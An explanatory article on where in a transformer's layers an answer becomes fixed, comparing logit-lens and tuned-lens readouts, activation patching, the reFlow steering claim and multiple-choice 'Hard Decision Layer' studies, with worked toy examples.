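# At What Layer Does a Transformer Fix Its Answer, and Does the Layer Depend on the Task?

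## What does it mean for a transformer to fix its answer at a certain layer?

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces it as the standard architecture for large language models. It consists mainly of a stack of layers, and the text passes through all of them each time the model produces a piece of output. Researchers can read and change the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. When they do, the answer often seems settled some way before the last layer. Several studies have reported a layer or range of layers after which a given kind of edit no longer changes the model's answer. This is called the crystallisation boundary, or commitment layer. Anyone who wants to catch a bad answer before it comes out, or to change it, has to choose a layer to work at,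 which is much harder if the boundary moves from one task to another.

### From a prompt to a next word

A transformer first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The prompt "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens, one for each word. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each token position now has its own vector, and the layers work on these vectors.

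Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At the position of "is", it computes a weight for each token up to and including "is", then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In a model that generates text from left to right, attention can draw only on the same position and earlier ones, so information can travel from "France" to "is" but not from "is" to "France". The MLP processes each position separately, so it transforms the vector at "is" without access to the other four positions.

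Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, which is why course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an engineering college, recommend picturing a transformer as a set of streams, one per token. The usual name for the running vector at a position is the residual stream. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, a study from Microsoft Research, write one step of it as

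$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$$

where $h_l$ stands for the vectors after layer $l$ and $f_l$ for everything that layer $l$ computes, attention and feed-forward part together. In a model with $L$ layers the final vector is therefore a plain sum, the embedding plus $L$ updates.

The last step turns a vector into a prediction, and for the next word only the vector at the last position, "is", counts. The model rescales that vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. A function called softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are probabilities and add up to 1:

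$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the score of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "the", "Paris" is about 7.4 times as likely. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token and runs again.

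In the prompt, "France" is the source position, the token that carries the deciding information, and "is" is the answer position, whose final state the model uses to predict the next token. Whatever "France" contributes to the answer must reach "is" through attention at some layer. In a longer prompt, it may also move in stages through tokens in between.

Every layer adds to the sum in the same way, so a large enough update from the last layer could still change the top-ranked token. Whether a model fixes its answer at layer 18 of 36 therefore depends on what the other 18 layers do on a given prompt, which has to be tested by experiment.

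### The reFlow claim

One such claim comes from *reFlow*, a very small project that a developer who publishes as reuAC presented in March 2026 on the forum of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An ordinary transformer stores a separate, unstructured vector for each token. reFlow instead builds every token's vector from the same 1,024 "signals". One matrix, the recipe, holds the amount of each signal in each token, and a second holds the vector for each signal. The model uses the product of the two matrices both for the embedding at the start and for the scores at the end. This design is meant to let people read the model's internal states as mixtures of signals. The developer also reports an "information crystallization boundary", where semantic decisions "solidify around L12–L18" and interventions after that range have no effect.

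The post mentions a 32-layer version with 464 million parameters and a 36-layer version with 515 million, without linking the boundary to either. In the *reFlow* repository, reuAC designates the 36-layer version for interpretability work and uses it for the experiments in the instructions. The repository also describes the boundary a little more exactly, stating that interventions work at layers 0 to 12 and have no effect beyond layer 18. The claim appears to rest on the sentiment experiment, whose design also points to 36 layers. Its starting points in a 36-layer model are layers 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 and 35, whereas in a 32-layer model it would move in steps of five and test neither 12 nor 18. The experiment has no measurement between layers 12 and 18, so "12 to 18" looks like the gap between two test points and is not evidence that the answer becomes fixed gradually over six layers.

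The edit is a form of steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the residual stream to push the output towards some property. The prompt is "The food was absolutely terrible and the service was". The experiment averages the recipes of five favourable words such as "excellent", subtracts the average of five unfavourable ones, and adds the resulting direction at the last token after the chosen layer and every later layer. Starting at layer 0 therefore takes 36 additions and starting at layer 30 takes six, so a later start reduces the total push as well as the number of remaining layers. An early start changed the continuation from "terrible" to "great".

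All this is one developer's report on one small, weak model, which reuAC trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text with four graphics cards. On "The capital of France is", the model's most probable next word had a probability of 8.31%. Removing a single signal cut that to 0.03%. Because that signal is mostly associated with words like "the", "a" and "in", the most probable word was probably not "Paris". When a reader asked whether the boundary depends on the task, reuAC ran a further test and reported that it lies deeper for longer contexts. However, the reader's question can't be answered clearly until "boundary" is defined.

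### Three depths in place of one

The claim that a model has fixed "Paris" by layer 18 could mean that a researcher can read "Paris" off the internal state from layer 18 on. It could also mean that changing "France" to another country after layer 18 no longer affects the output, or that the state at "is" after layer 18 is enough to determine the output, whatever happens at the other positions. These are different facts about the model, and they require different experiments.

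The first method, reading, does not interfere with the run. The researcher takes the vector at "is" after each layer and either applies the model's own final step to it, a method called the logit lens, or trains a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the answer from it. The readout depth is the earliest layer at which the lens or probe gives the final answer and keeps giving it at every later layer. If the answer token leads at layer 10, drops back at layer 14 and leads again from layer 25 on, the readout depth is 25. Studies use different criteria. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the earliest layer at which the lens rank of the model's final predicted token crosses a chosen threshold. A threshold of tenth place will often give a shallower depth than a threshold of first place on the same model and prompt.

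A property that a probe can read from a model's internal states may also play no part in the model's output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from transformers that predict closing brackets. A probe recovered the nesting depth from the internal states with a correlation of 0.67, but removing the nesting depth from those states did not reduce accuracy on the harder test sequences.

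One way to learn what the model uses is activation patching, in which researchers run two prompts, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is", and copy a vector from the first run into the second. Copying the vector at "France" over the vector at "Germany" before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word, so the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris". Making the same copy after the last layer cannot change the answer, because no attention remains to carry the vector's information to "is". The patch stops working somewhere in between. The last effective layer is the deepest layer at which a given edit at a given position still changes the answer.

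Because of how transformers are built, every model has a depth after which edits at the source position have no effect. Experiments can find where that depth lies, and the loss of effect may be gradual. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tracks it in conversations where a model's own "Yes" or "No" to one question affects its later answers. The experimenters patch the "Yes" state into the "No" conversation at the first token of the answer, at 13 evenly spaced layers, and measure how much of the effect on later answers the patch reproduces. The share is 1 at the embedding and falls as later positions take in the information. They report a band of layers, from the last tested layer with a share of at least 0.9 to the first later one with a share of at most 0.1, which describes a gradual decline more accurately than a single layer number would.

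The layer at which an answer appears fixed can depend on which token position is patched. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies how models prepare a rhyme by patching the last word of a line and the line break after it. In Gemma-3-27B, control over the rhyme moves from the word to the line break at around layer 30. Someone who patched only the word would wrongly conclude that the rhyme is fixed after that layer, even though patching the line break can still change it. This shift does not occur in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the word remains effective and patching the line break never becomes effective.

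Patching the answer position gives the opposite curve. Copying the vector at "is" from the France run into the Germany run at an early layer leaves the answer as "Berlin", because that vector does not yet contain any information about France. Copying it after the last layer must produce "Paris", because only the final scoring step remains. The transfer depth is the earliest layer at which patching the answer position carries over the other prompt's answer. The change can be sharp. In the bracket transformers, patching the position of the closing bracket before the attention part of layer 1 restored essentially none of the correct behaviour, while patching it at or after that point restored all of it.

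According to Curth and colleagues, a successful patch of this kind implies that everything relevant about the changed word has reached the answer position, and that no later layer brings in conflicting information from the unpatched positions. Their prompts are short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". They change one relation and patch either the changed word or the final token. Between the layers where patching the changed word works and those where patching the final token works, there can be a stretch where neither patch has much effect. They take this stretch to be the part of the network that mixes information across tokens.

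In a hypothetical 32-layer model, patching "France" might work up to layer 16, patching "is" might carry "Paris" over from layer 20, and the logit lens might show "Paris" from layer 24. At layer 18, neither patch is enough by itself. At layer 22, the state at "is" already determines the output, but in a form that the lens does not yet decode. Layers 16, 20 and 24 could each be called the layer at which the model fixed its answer. The order could also differ, because the lens may show "Paris" at a layer after which attention to "Germany" would still change the answer.

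The reFlow boundary is a last effective layer for steering the answer position in a particular direction, at the strengths that reuAC tried. It is not a readout depth, and it doesn't show when the source position stops mattering, because the sentiment experiment never edits the source. It also can't hold for interventions in general, because replacing the whole vector at the answer position must succeed at the end of the stack, in reFlow as in any other transformer.

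### Layer numbers and relative depth

Even when the edit and the position are settled, "layer 18" means little without the number of layers in the model. Relative depth is the layer number divided by that total. Layer 18 is at 56% of a 32-layer model and 50% of a 36-layer one, so the boundary's relative depth is uncertain as long as it is unclear which reFlow model the forum post refers to. The relative depth of layer 18 varies much more across the open models whose layer counts Curth and colleagues list.

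| Model | Layers | Layer 12 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 75% | does not exist |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 43% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 38% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 33% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 30% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25% | 38% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of layers. Qwen2.5-3B has eight more layers than Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has more than any other model in the table. This makes it easy to misjudge a layer's relative depth. In the forum thread about *reFlow*, the reader who asked about tasks compared the 12-to-18 range with layer 27 of a model they described as "Qwen 7B, 32 layers". Layer 27 is 84% of the way through a 32-layer model, but it would be 96% of the way through Qwen2-7B or Qwen2.5-7B, which have 28 layers. Counting conventions add a smaller error. The reFlow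 repository counts from layer 0, so its layer 18 is the nineteenth of 36, which moves it from 50% to 53%.

Comparing models by relative depth assumes that a model with twice as many layers uses twice as many for each stage of work. Some evidence supports this. Using the logit lens, Curth and colleagues found that family words such as "daughter" become readable around two-thirds of the way through all their models, which range from 12 to 48 layers. The exact point varied between model families. It came latest in the Qwen2.5 models and earliest in Phi-4, although their architectures are similar, and they suspect that differences in training are the cause. A gap of a few percentage points between two models from different families is therefore weak evidence that their tasks differ in depth.

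## From which layer can the final answer be read?

The readout depth is the easiest of the three depths to measure because it takes only one ordinary forward pass. The hard part is turning each layer's vector into a ranking of tokens. The model applies its scoring step only to the last layer's vector, and training doesn't require that step to give sensible results for earlier layers.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

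The logit lens, which dates from a blog post of 2020, applies the scoring step anyway, to the vector $h_l$ after any layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_l)$$

As before, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the rescaling and $W_U$ is the scoring matrix, also called the unembedding matrix. Using the lens amounts to setting the updates from all later layers to zero.

A toy model with five layers, vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see it at work. Let the rows of the scoring matrix be (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (−1, 0.5) for "Lyon", and leave out the rescaling. A vector $(x, y)$ then gives "the" a score of $x$, "Paris" a score of $y$ and "Lyon" a score of $-x + 0.5y$. Suppose the answer position of "The capital of France is" holds these vectors:

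| After layer | Vector | "the" | "Paris" | "Lyon" | Top token | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | the | 26% |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | Paris | 67% |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | −2 | 2 | 3 | Lyon | 27% |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2.5 | Paris | 62% |
| 5 | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 2 | Paris | 87% |

"Paris" is the top token after layer 2, but "Lyon" then replaces it. "Paris" becomes the top token again after layer 4 and remains so, which makes the readout depth 4. Measuring depth by the first layer at which "Paris" is the top token would give 2. Layer 5 doesn't change the top token, but it raises the probability of "Paris" by 25 percentage points.

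The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define it as

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

where $A_l$ is a square matrix and $b_l$ a vector. The model's own weights stay frozen. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average of

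$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{lens},\,l}\big)$$

over a large sample of text. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The target is the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct. Training a full set of corrections takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards.

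In the toy model, suppose that layers 4 and 5 each add (1, 1) on nearly every prompt. Training can then leave $A_3$ as the identity matrix and set $b_3$ to (2, 2). The tuned lens moves the vector after layer 3 from (−2, 2) to (0, 4) and gives "Paris". The logit lens gave "Lyon" only because it left out the (2, 2) that layers 4 and 5 add. The readout depth falls from 4 to 3, although the model and the prompt are the same. It falls further if the update from layer 3 is just as regular.

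### How each lens can mislead

Intermediate layers often hold information in a different format from the last layer. The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues found that it fails on several other models. On one passage, it gave no interpretable tokens for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, whereas the tuned lens did. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers.

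They also measured how far the logit lens favours some tokens over others by averaging its predictions over a large sample of text and comparing them with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits. Constant updates like the one in the toy model are part of the cause. A few entries of the vector can also take extreme values at some layers and not at others, and the directions that carry most of the variation drift from layer to layer. When the logit lens finds an answer only in late layers, the model may therefore have computed it much earlier and converted it into the output format later.

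A trained lens can err in the other direction and show an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose that after layer 15 the vector at "is" encodes that the country is France and that a capital is wanted, and that layer 20 retrieves "Paris". If a linear map can turn this information into the right capital for enough countries, training will favour that map because it brings the lens closer to the final output. The lens will then show "Paris" at layer 15. Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens to match the model's output instead of the true next token removes the incentive to learn more than the model has learned. This is a good way to keep the lens from learning facts the model lacks, but it doesn't stop the lens from computing an answer at an earlier layer than the model does. The main limit on this error is that the lens is simple, since a single linear map can't reproduce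 everything that many layers of attention and feed-forward networks do.

Their causal test doesn't settle whether the model has already fixed its answer at the layer where the lens reads it, either. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, then erased each one from the model's own state and measured the change in its output. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens and little to the model. So the lens draws on information that the model uses. But a direction that stands for "France" would pass this test too, because erasing it would also ruin a lookup five layers later.

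The choice of lens can reverse which prompts appear to need more layers. Belrose and colleagues computed the readout depth of individual questions in Pythia-12B and compared it with how late in training the model's answer to each question stopped changing. They expected questions that take longer to learn to need more layers. On a task that involves recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the 11 tasks they list.

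An answer that leads at a middle layer can also lose that lead later. In one experiment, the worked examples in the prompt had wrong labels, and in three models the accuracy of the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The definition of readout depth therefore requires the answer to stay on top.

### From frequent words to specific ones

On ordinary text, the tuned lens's top predictions in early layers are mostly common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applies the lens to four models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of the top-ranked tokens from early layers, and almost all of the rare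 ones.

The researchers call this "guess-then-refine". In their account, the model's best guess with little context is a frequent token like "the", and more specific words replace it as attention brings in the rest of the sentence. But these early guesses could instead be an artefact of the lens. If a vector held no information about the next token, training would push the lens towards the model's average prediction, which ranks the most frequent tokens highest. The plain logit lens shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, which the researchers attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

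They tested whether the lens's training gives too much weight to common tokens. They trained a new lens in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers. Word counts are therefore unlikely to explain the result. It is still weak evidence that the model has made a guess, because an early vector with almost no information about the next word would produce the same result.

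The later part of the process is more informative because the lens has to distinguish one prompt from another there. The researchers recorded the first layer at which the eventual output ranked first. For determiners such as "the", this was around layer 5 of 32 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, it was closer to layer 20. For factual questions, single-token answers first ranked top at around layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama, while the first token of a longer answer did so at around layer 25 in both.

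In Pythia, the three tokens of an answer such as "New York City" first led at around layers 27, 20 and 12. When the model has to produce "City", the prompt already ends in "New York", so little is left to work out. These figures cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers no longer needed more layers on average than single-token ones. First-lead layers are generally shallower than readout depths, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time a token crossed the threshold.

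In the influential paper *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) divide a transformer's layers into four stages. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine word pieces and neighbouring tokens into units | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens; deleting the first layer ruins the output |
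| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning and context | Probes improve, but the logit lens makes little progress |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftovers and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

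Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as "fuzzy", and more than one stage can run at the same time. Later work suggests that the first stage can be very brief. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used activation patching to trace the joining of English word pieces in Llama-2-7B to layer 1, where attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

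Lad and colleagues claim that little progress towards a prediction happens before the halfway point, but they base this on the logit lens, which has all the weaknesses described above. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens and found that predictions tend to improve smoothly from layer to layer. Some of the change at the midpoint could therefore be a change of format, after which the vectors line up better with the scoring matrix, rather than the start of work on the answer. The neuron counts are separate evidence that something changes there. Neurons that promote tokens are most common at around 85% of the depth, so many layers contribute to the final ranking.

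After the top token has settled, the layers still reorder the tokens below it. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) defines a token's saturation layer as the layer after which it keeps its final rank. For the top-ranked token, this is the readout depth under the logit lens. In GPT-2 XL, on 60,000 tokens of news text, candidate tokens tended to settle in order of rank. In one example, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. The researchers explain this pattern as a series of tasks, in which the model determines one token and then the next. A simple classifier identified which rank was being settled from a layer's vector with 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

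However, they found much the same order, down to the fourth rank, in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights, which has no answers to decide between. Simple statistics might explain this. Among tens of thousands of scores, the gap between first and second place tends to be wider than the gap between second and third, so late updates of a given size change the lower ranks more easily. The top token can therefore become stable without any real decision, and evidence of a decision has to come from how the settling depends on the prompt.

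### Multiple choice and the Hard Decision Layer

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to follow how an answer settles, because only a few tokens are valid answers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tracks the ranks of these tokens on four tasks, including MMLU, a broad exam with the options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The valid options usually rose to the top ranks within the first half of the model, but their order took much longer to settle. On MMLU, the highest-ranked option in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with a preference for A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer.

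The researchers checked this division with activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They copied the vector at the answer position from a run on a film review into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. In three of the four models, this change happened close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options in the top ranks. The exception was Llama-3-8B, where invalid tokens such as "neutral" and lower-case letters stayed near the top for longer.

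The experiment counts either "positive" or "negative" as a success, so it locates the depth at which the answer position determines the set of possible answers, but not the depth at which it specifies one of them.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, look for that choice. They apply the logit lens to the answer position after every layer and rank the four option letters against each other, ignoring all other tokens. For each question they follow the letter that the model finally outputs, and average its rank over the dataset. The Hard Decision Layer is the layer at which this average improves most:

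$$l_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_l \left[\, \bar{r}_{l-1} - \bar{r}_l \,\right]$$

Here $\bar{r}_l$ is the average rank after layer $l$, and 1 is the best rank. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the layer where the letter loses most ground, but its description and results fit the version above.)

They tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from each of four datasets: CommonsenseQA, QASC (which requires combining facts), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). Every question had four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

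| Model | Layers | Hard Decision Layer | On SuperGPQA | CommonsenseQA accuracy before it | After it | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 | 23 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 | 33 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The captions are inconsistent about whether "before" and "after" refer to single layers or to averages over all layers on each side, so small differences between these accuracies mean little.

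Every model has a Hard Decision Layer by definition, since some layer must produce the largest improvement. The important questions are how large that improvement is and whether it stays at the same layer. In Qwen3-4B the improvement is very large. On QASC, the average rank of the eventual answer went from 2.31, close to the 2.5 expected from a random order, to 1.04 in a single layer.

The other models don't settle on an answer as suddenly. In Llama on MMLU-Pro, the average rank was still 1.97 after layer 18. Since no letter can rank below fourth, another letter must have been leading on at least 33 of the 100 questions. For those questions, the readout depth is greater than the Hard Decision Layer. Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA also kept rising after the step, from 0.63 to 0.80. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that the layers after the step can be removed without loss on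 multiple-choice tasks, which looks plausible for Qwen but wrong for Llama.

The layer where the answer becomes readable is fairly stable. It stayed the same when Qwen and Llama had three or five options. After additional training on each dataset, it changed in only one case: Llama's layer on SuperGPQA moved from 23 to 18, in line with its other results. The original 23 may be noise, because Llama's final accuracy on that dataset was 0.32, which is little better than guessing given a standard error of about five percentage points on 100 questions.

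Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also notice that the layer comes earlier in larger models, at 56% of the depth in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 80% in the 2-billion-parameter Granite. But they tested only one model from each of four families, so the difference could as easily be due to family as to size.

### Choosing an option or writing its letter

Before layer 25, the lens shows no sign of the answer in Qwen3-4B, but it tracks only four letters at one token position. To answer with a letter, a model has to identify the correct option and then find its label. If the model represents the correct option in some form other than a letter, or at an earlier token, the lens will miss it.

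Studies of how models answer such questions suggest that the two steps are separate. Attention in each layer is split among several heads, each of which computes its own weights and moves its own information. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied these heads in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. Some heads attend from the final token to the letter of the correct option and copy that letter to the output. They find the right letter partly by using a signal for the option's place in the list. In preliminary experiments, the researchers traced a crucial input to these heads back to a head in layer 24, less than a third of the way up, which moves information from the text of the correct option to the final token.

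The smaller models in the same family can complete the first step and fail at the second. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when Lieberum and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, and 32% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with the letters and 65% with the answer texts.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked the steps layer by layer in a smaller model, the 32-layer Olmo-7B-Instruct. They ran it on pairs of prompts that had the same question but put the correct option in different places, and copied the vector at the answer position from one run to the other. From layer 24 on, the copied vector carried over the other prompt's answer. With the logit lens, the largest gains for the correct letter came at layers 26 and 29. The answer position therefore held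 the information needed for the answer a few layers before the lens could show it, so the lens alone would have placed the choice too late.

Unusual labels separate the steps further. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, the lens first showed some probability for A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and then an abrupt switch to the right letters at layer 29. Patching showed the same delay, with the new letters clearly favored only from layer 29. That layer also mattered when Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between a prompt with letters and one with the numbers 1 to 4, keeping the correct option in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the correct option's position and layer 29 encodes its label.

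The important layers were also much the same for a trivial task, where the prompt contains the colour to be named, and for HellaSwag, a harder task of choosing how a passage continues. If the model worked out the answer at layer 24, the easy task should have needed fewer layers. A fixed layer fits better with a step that all multiple-choice questions share, such as retrieving the result and attaching a label to it. The same reasoning applies to the Hard Decision Layer, which is nearly the same for questions about everyday common sense and graduate-level science.

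The most direct evidence comes from probing tokens before the answer. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B to predict which option the model would choose. The probes succeeded from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

The researchers then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place. At the line break, the unchanged probes still identified the position of the winning option, but no longer its letter. Near the answer, in the late layers, the probes identified the new letter. The model appears to have information about the winning option before it reaches the word "Answer", and to add the letter at the end.

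It is less clear whether the model uses that early information. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the vector that the probe reads with the same part from another run. Replacing it after the last option had almost no effect on the output, but replacing it at the opening bracket, just before the answer, had a strong effect. The summary that the probe finds after the last option may therefore be a by-product that the model doesn't use to answer.

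A second experiment suggests what the model could be using instead of the summary. At the end of each option, a different probe is used to predict whether that option is correct. When the researchers transferred this signal from the right option to a wrong one, Llama's score for the wrong option's letter closed 75 to 87% of the gap between the two runs. In Qwen3-8B, it closed 38 to 45%. Later attention could collect these signals directly from the options. Wong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the contrast with the first experiment, because the two edits change different amounts of the vector.

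None of this work tested Qwen3-4B at layer 25, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used only the logit lens, but one of their results supports the same interpretation. They relabelled the QASC options with Roman numerals, which can't change which option is right. Qwen's accuracy after layer 25 fell from 0.70 to 0.57, but its final accuracy was 0.77, slightly higher than the 0.72 with letters. So on many questions, the model had what it needed to answer correctly but took longer to produce the label. The Hard Decision Layer is best understood as the depth at which the label becomes readable at the answer position. The model may have chosen the option at that layer or any earlier one.

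## From which layer do interventions stop changing the answer?

Researchers also change a vector and let the later layers run to test whether those layers depend on it, which reading the vector can't show. If the answer stays the same, either it no longer depended on what they changed, or later layers compensated for the change. Repeating the edit at every layer gives a curve of its effect against depth. The shape of the curve depends on which token they edit and how, and the layer from which edits stop changing the answer also depends on how small an effect they count as none.

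### Patching one position at a time

With the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", activation patching has four steps:

1. Run the model on the France prompt and save the vector at every position after every layer.
2. Run it on the Italy prompt and record the scores of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on the Italy prompt again, but after a chosen layer, replace the vector at one position with the vector saved from the France run. The later layers then work on the altered state.
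4. Compare the scores of "Paris" and "Rome" with those from the unedited runs.

Researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer and position of interest. They can simply record whether the answer switches to "Paris", but a normalised recovery score also shows partial effects. Let $d$ be the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" at the end of a run. In the version that Curth and colleagues use, the recovery is

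$$R = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Italy}}}{d_{\text{France}} - d_{\text{Italy}}}\right\}$$

Recovery is 0 if the patch had no effect or pushed the scores the wrong way, and 1 if it closed the whole gap between the two runs. The score means little if the model gives the same answer to both prompts, so Curth and colleagues kept only the stories in which the changed word also changed the model's answer.

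Take an invented model with 32 layers, in which $d$ is 6 for the France prompt and −4 for the Italy prompt. The answer switches to "Paris" when $d$ rises above zero, which corresponds to a recovery of 0.4. Patching the Italy run might give these results:

| Patch after layer | $d$, "Italy" patched | Recovery | Answer | $d$, "is" patched | Recovery | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 6.0 | 1.00 | Paris | −4.0 | 0.00 | Rome |
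| 8 | 5.8 | 0.98 | Paris | −4.0 | 0.00 | Rome |
| 12 | 4.0 | 0.80 | Paris | −3.8 | 0.02 | Rome |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Paris | −2.5 | 0.15 | Rome |
| 18 | −1.0 | 0.30 | Rome | −0.5 | 0.35 | Rome |
| 20 | −2.5 | 0.15 | Rome | 2.0 | 0.60 | Paris |
| 24 | −3.8 | 0.02 | Rome | 5.0 | 0.90 | Paris |
| 32 | −4.0 | 0.00 | Rome | 6.0 | 1.00 | Paris |

Up to layer 12, attention has moved very little information about the country from "Italy" to "is". By layer 24, it has moved the information needed for the answer. Someone who patched only the country would report that edits stop working after layer 16, while someone who patched only "is" would report that edits start working at layer 20. Both would be describing the same movement of information from one position to the other.

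For this prompt, the recoveries from patching the country token and patching "is" at the same layer add up to exactly 1, as long as neither score is cut off at zero. Tokens before the country can't receive information from it, so their vectors are identical in both runs, and only the country token and "is" differ. Copying the vector at "France" into the Italy run produces a mixed state, with France at the country token and Italy at "is". Copying the vector at "is" from the Italy run into the France run produces the same state. If the model then answers "Paris", the country patch has succeeded and the patch at "is" has failed.

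This also explains layer 18, where neither patch changes the answer of the Italy run. Both mixed states give "Rome" there, so both patches would change the answer of the France run. The apparent gap between the two curves comes from patching in only one direction. Longer prompts can have a real gap because a token in between may hold the information, as in the family stories that Curth and colleagues used.

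### The handover in trained models

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) patched either the input word (such as the country or the verb) or the last token in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered eight kinds of fill-in-the-blank task, including capitals, past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols. In early and middle layers, patching the input word switched the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, while patching the last token switched it in about 2.4%. In late layers, the figures were 2 to 4% for the input word and 88 to 97% for the last token.

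Agarwal also tested what the last token contains before the handover, in one case by copying its vector from a prompt about Japan's language into a prompt about France's capital. When the vector came from an early layer, the model still answered "Paris", and when it came from a late layer, the model answered "Japanese". In between, it tended to answer "French". At those layers, the last token already determined that the answer would be a language, but the model still took the country from the country token.

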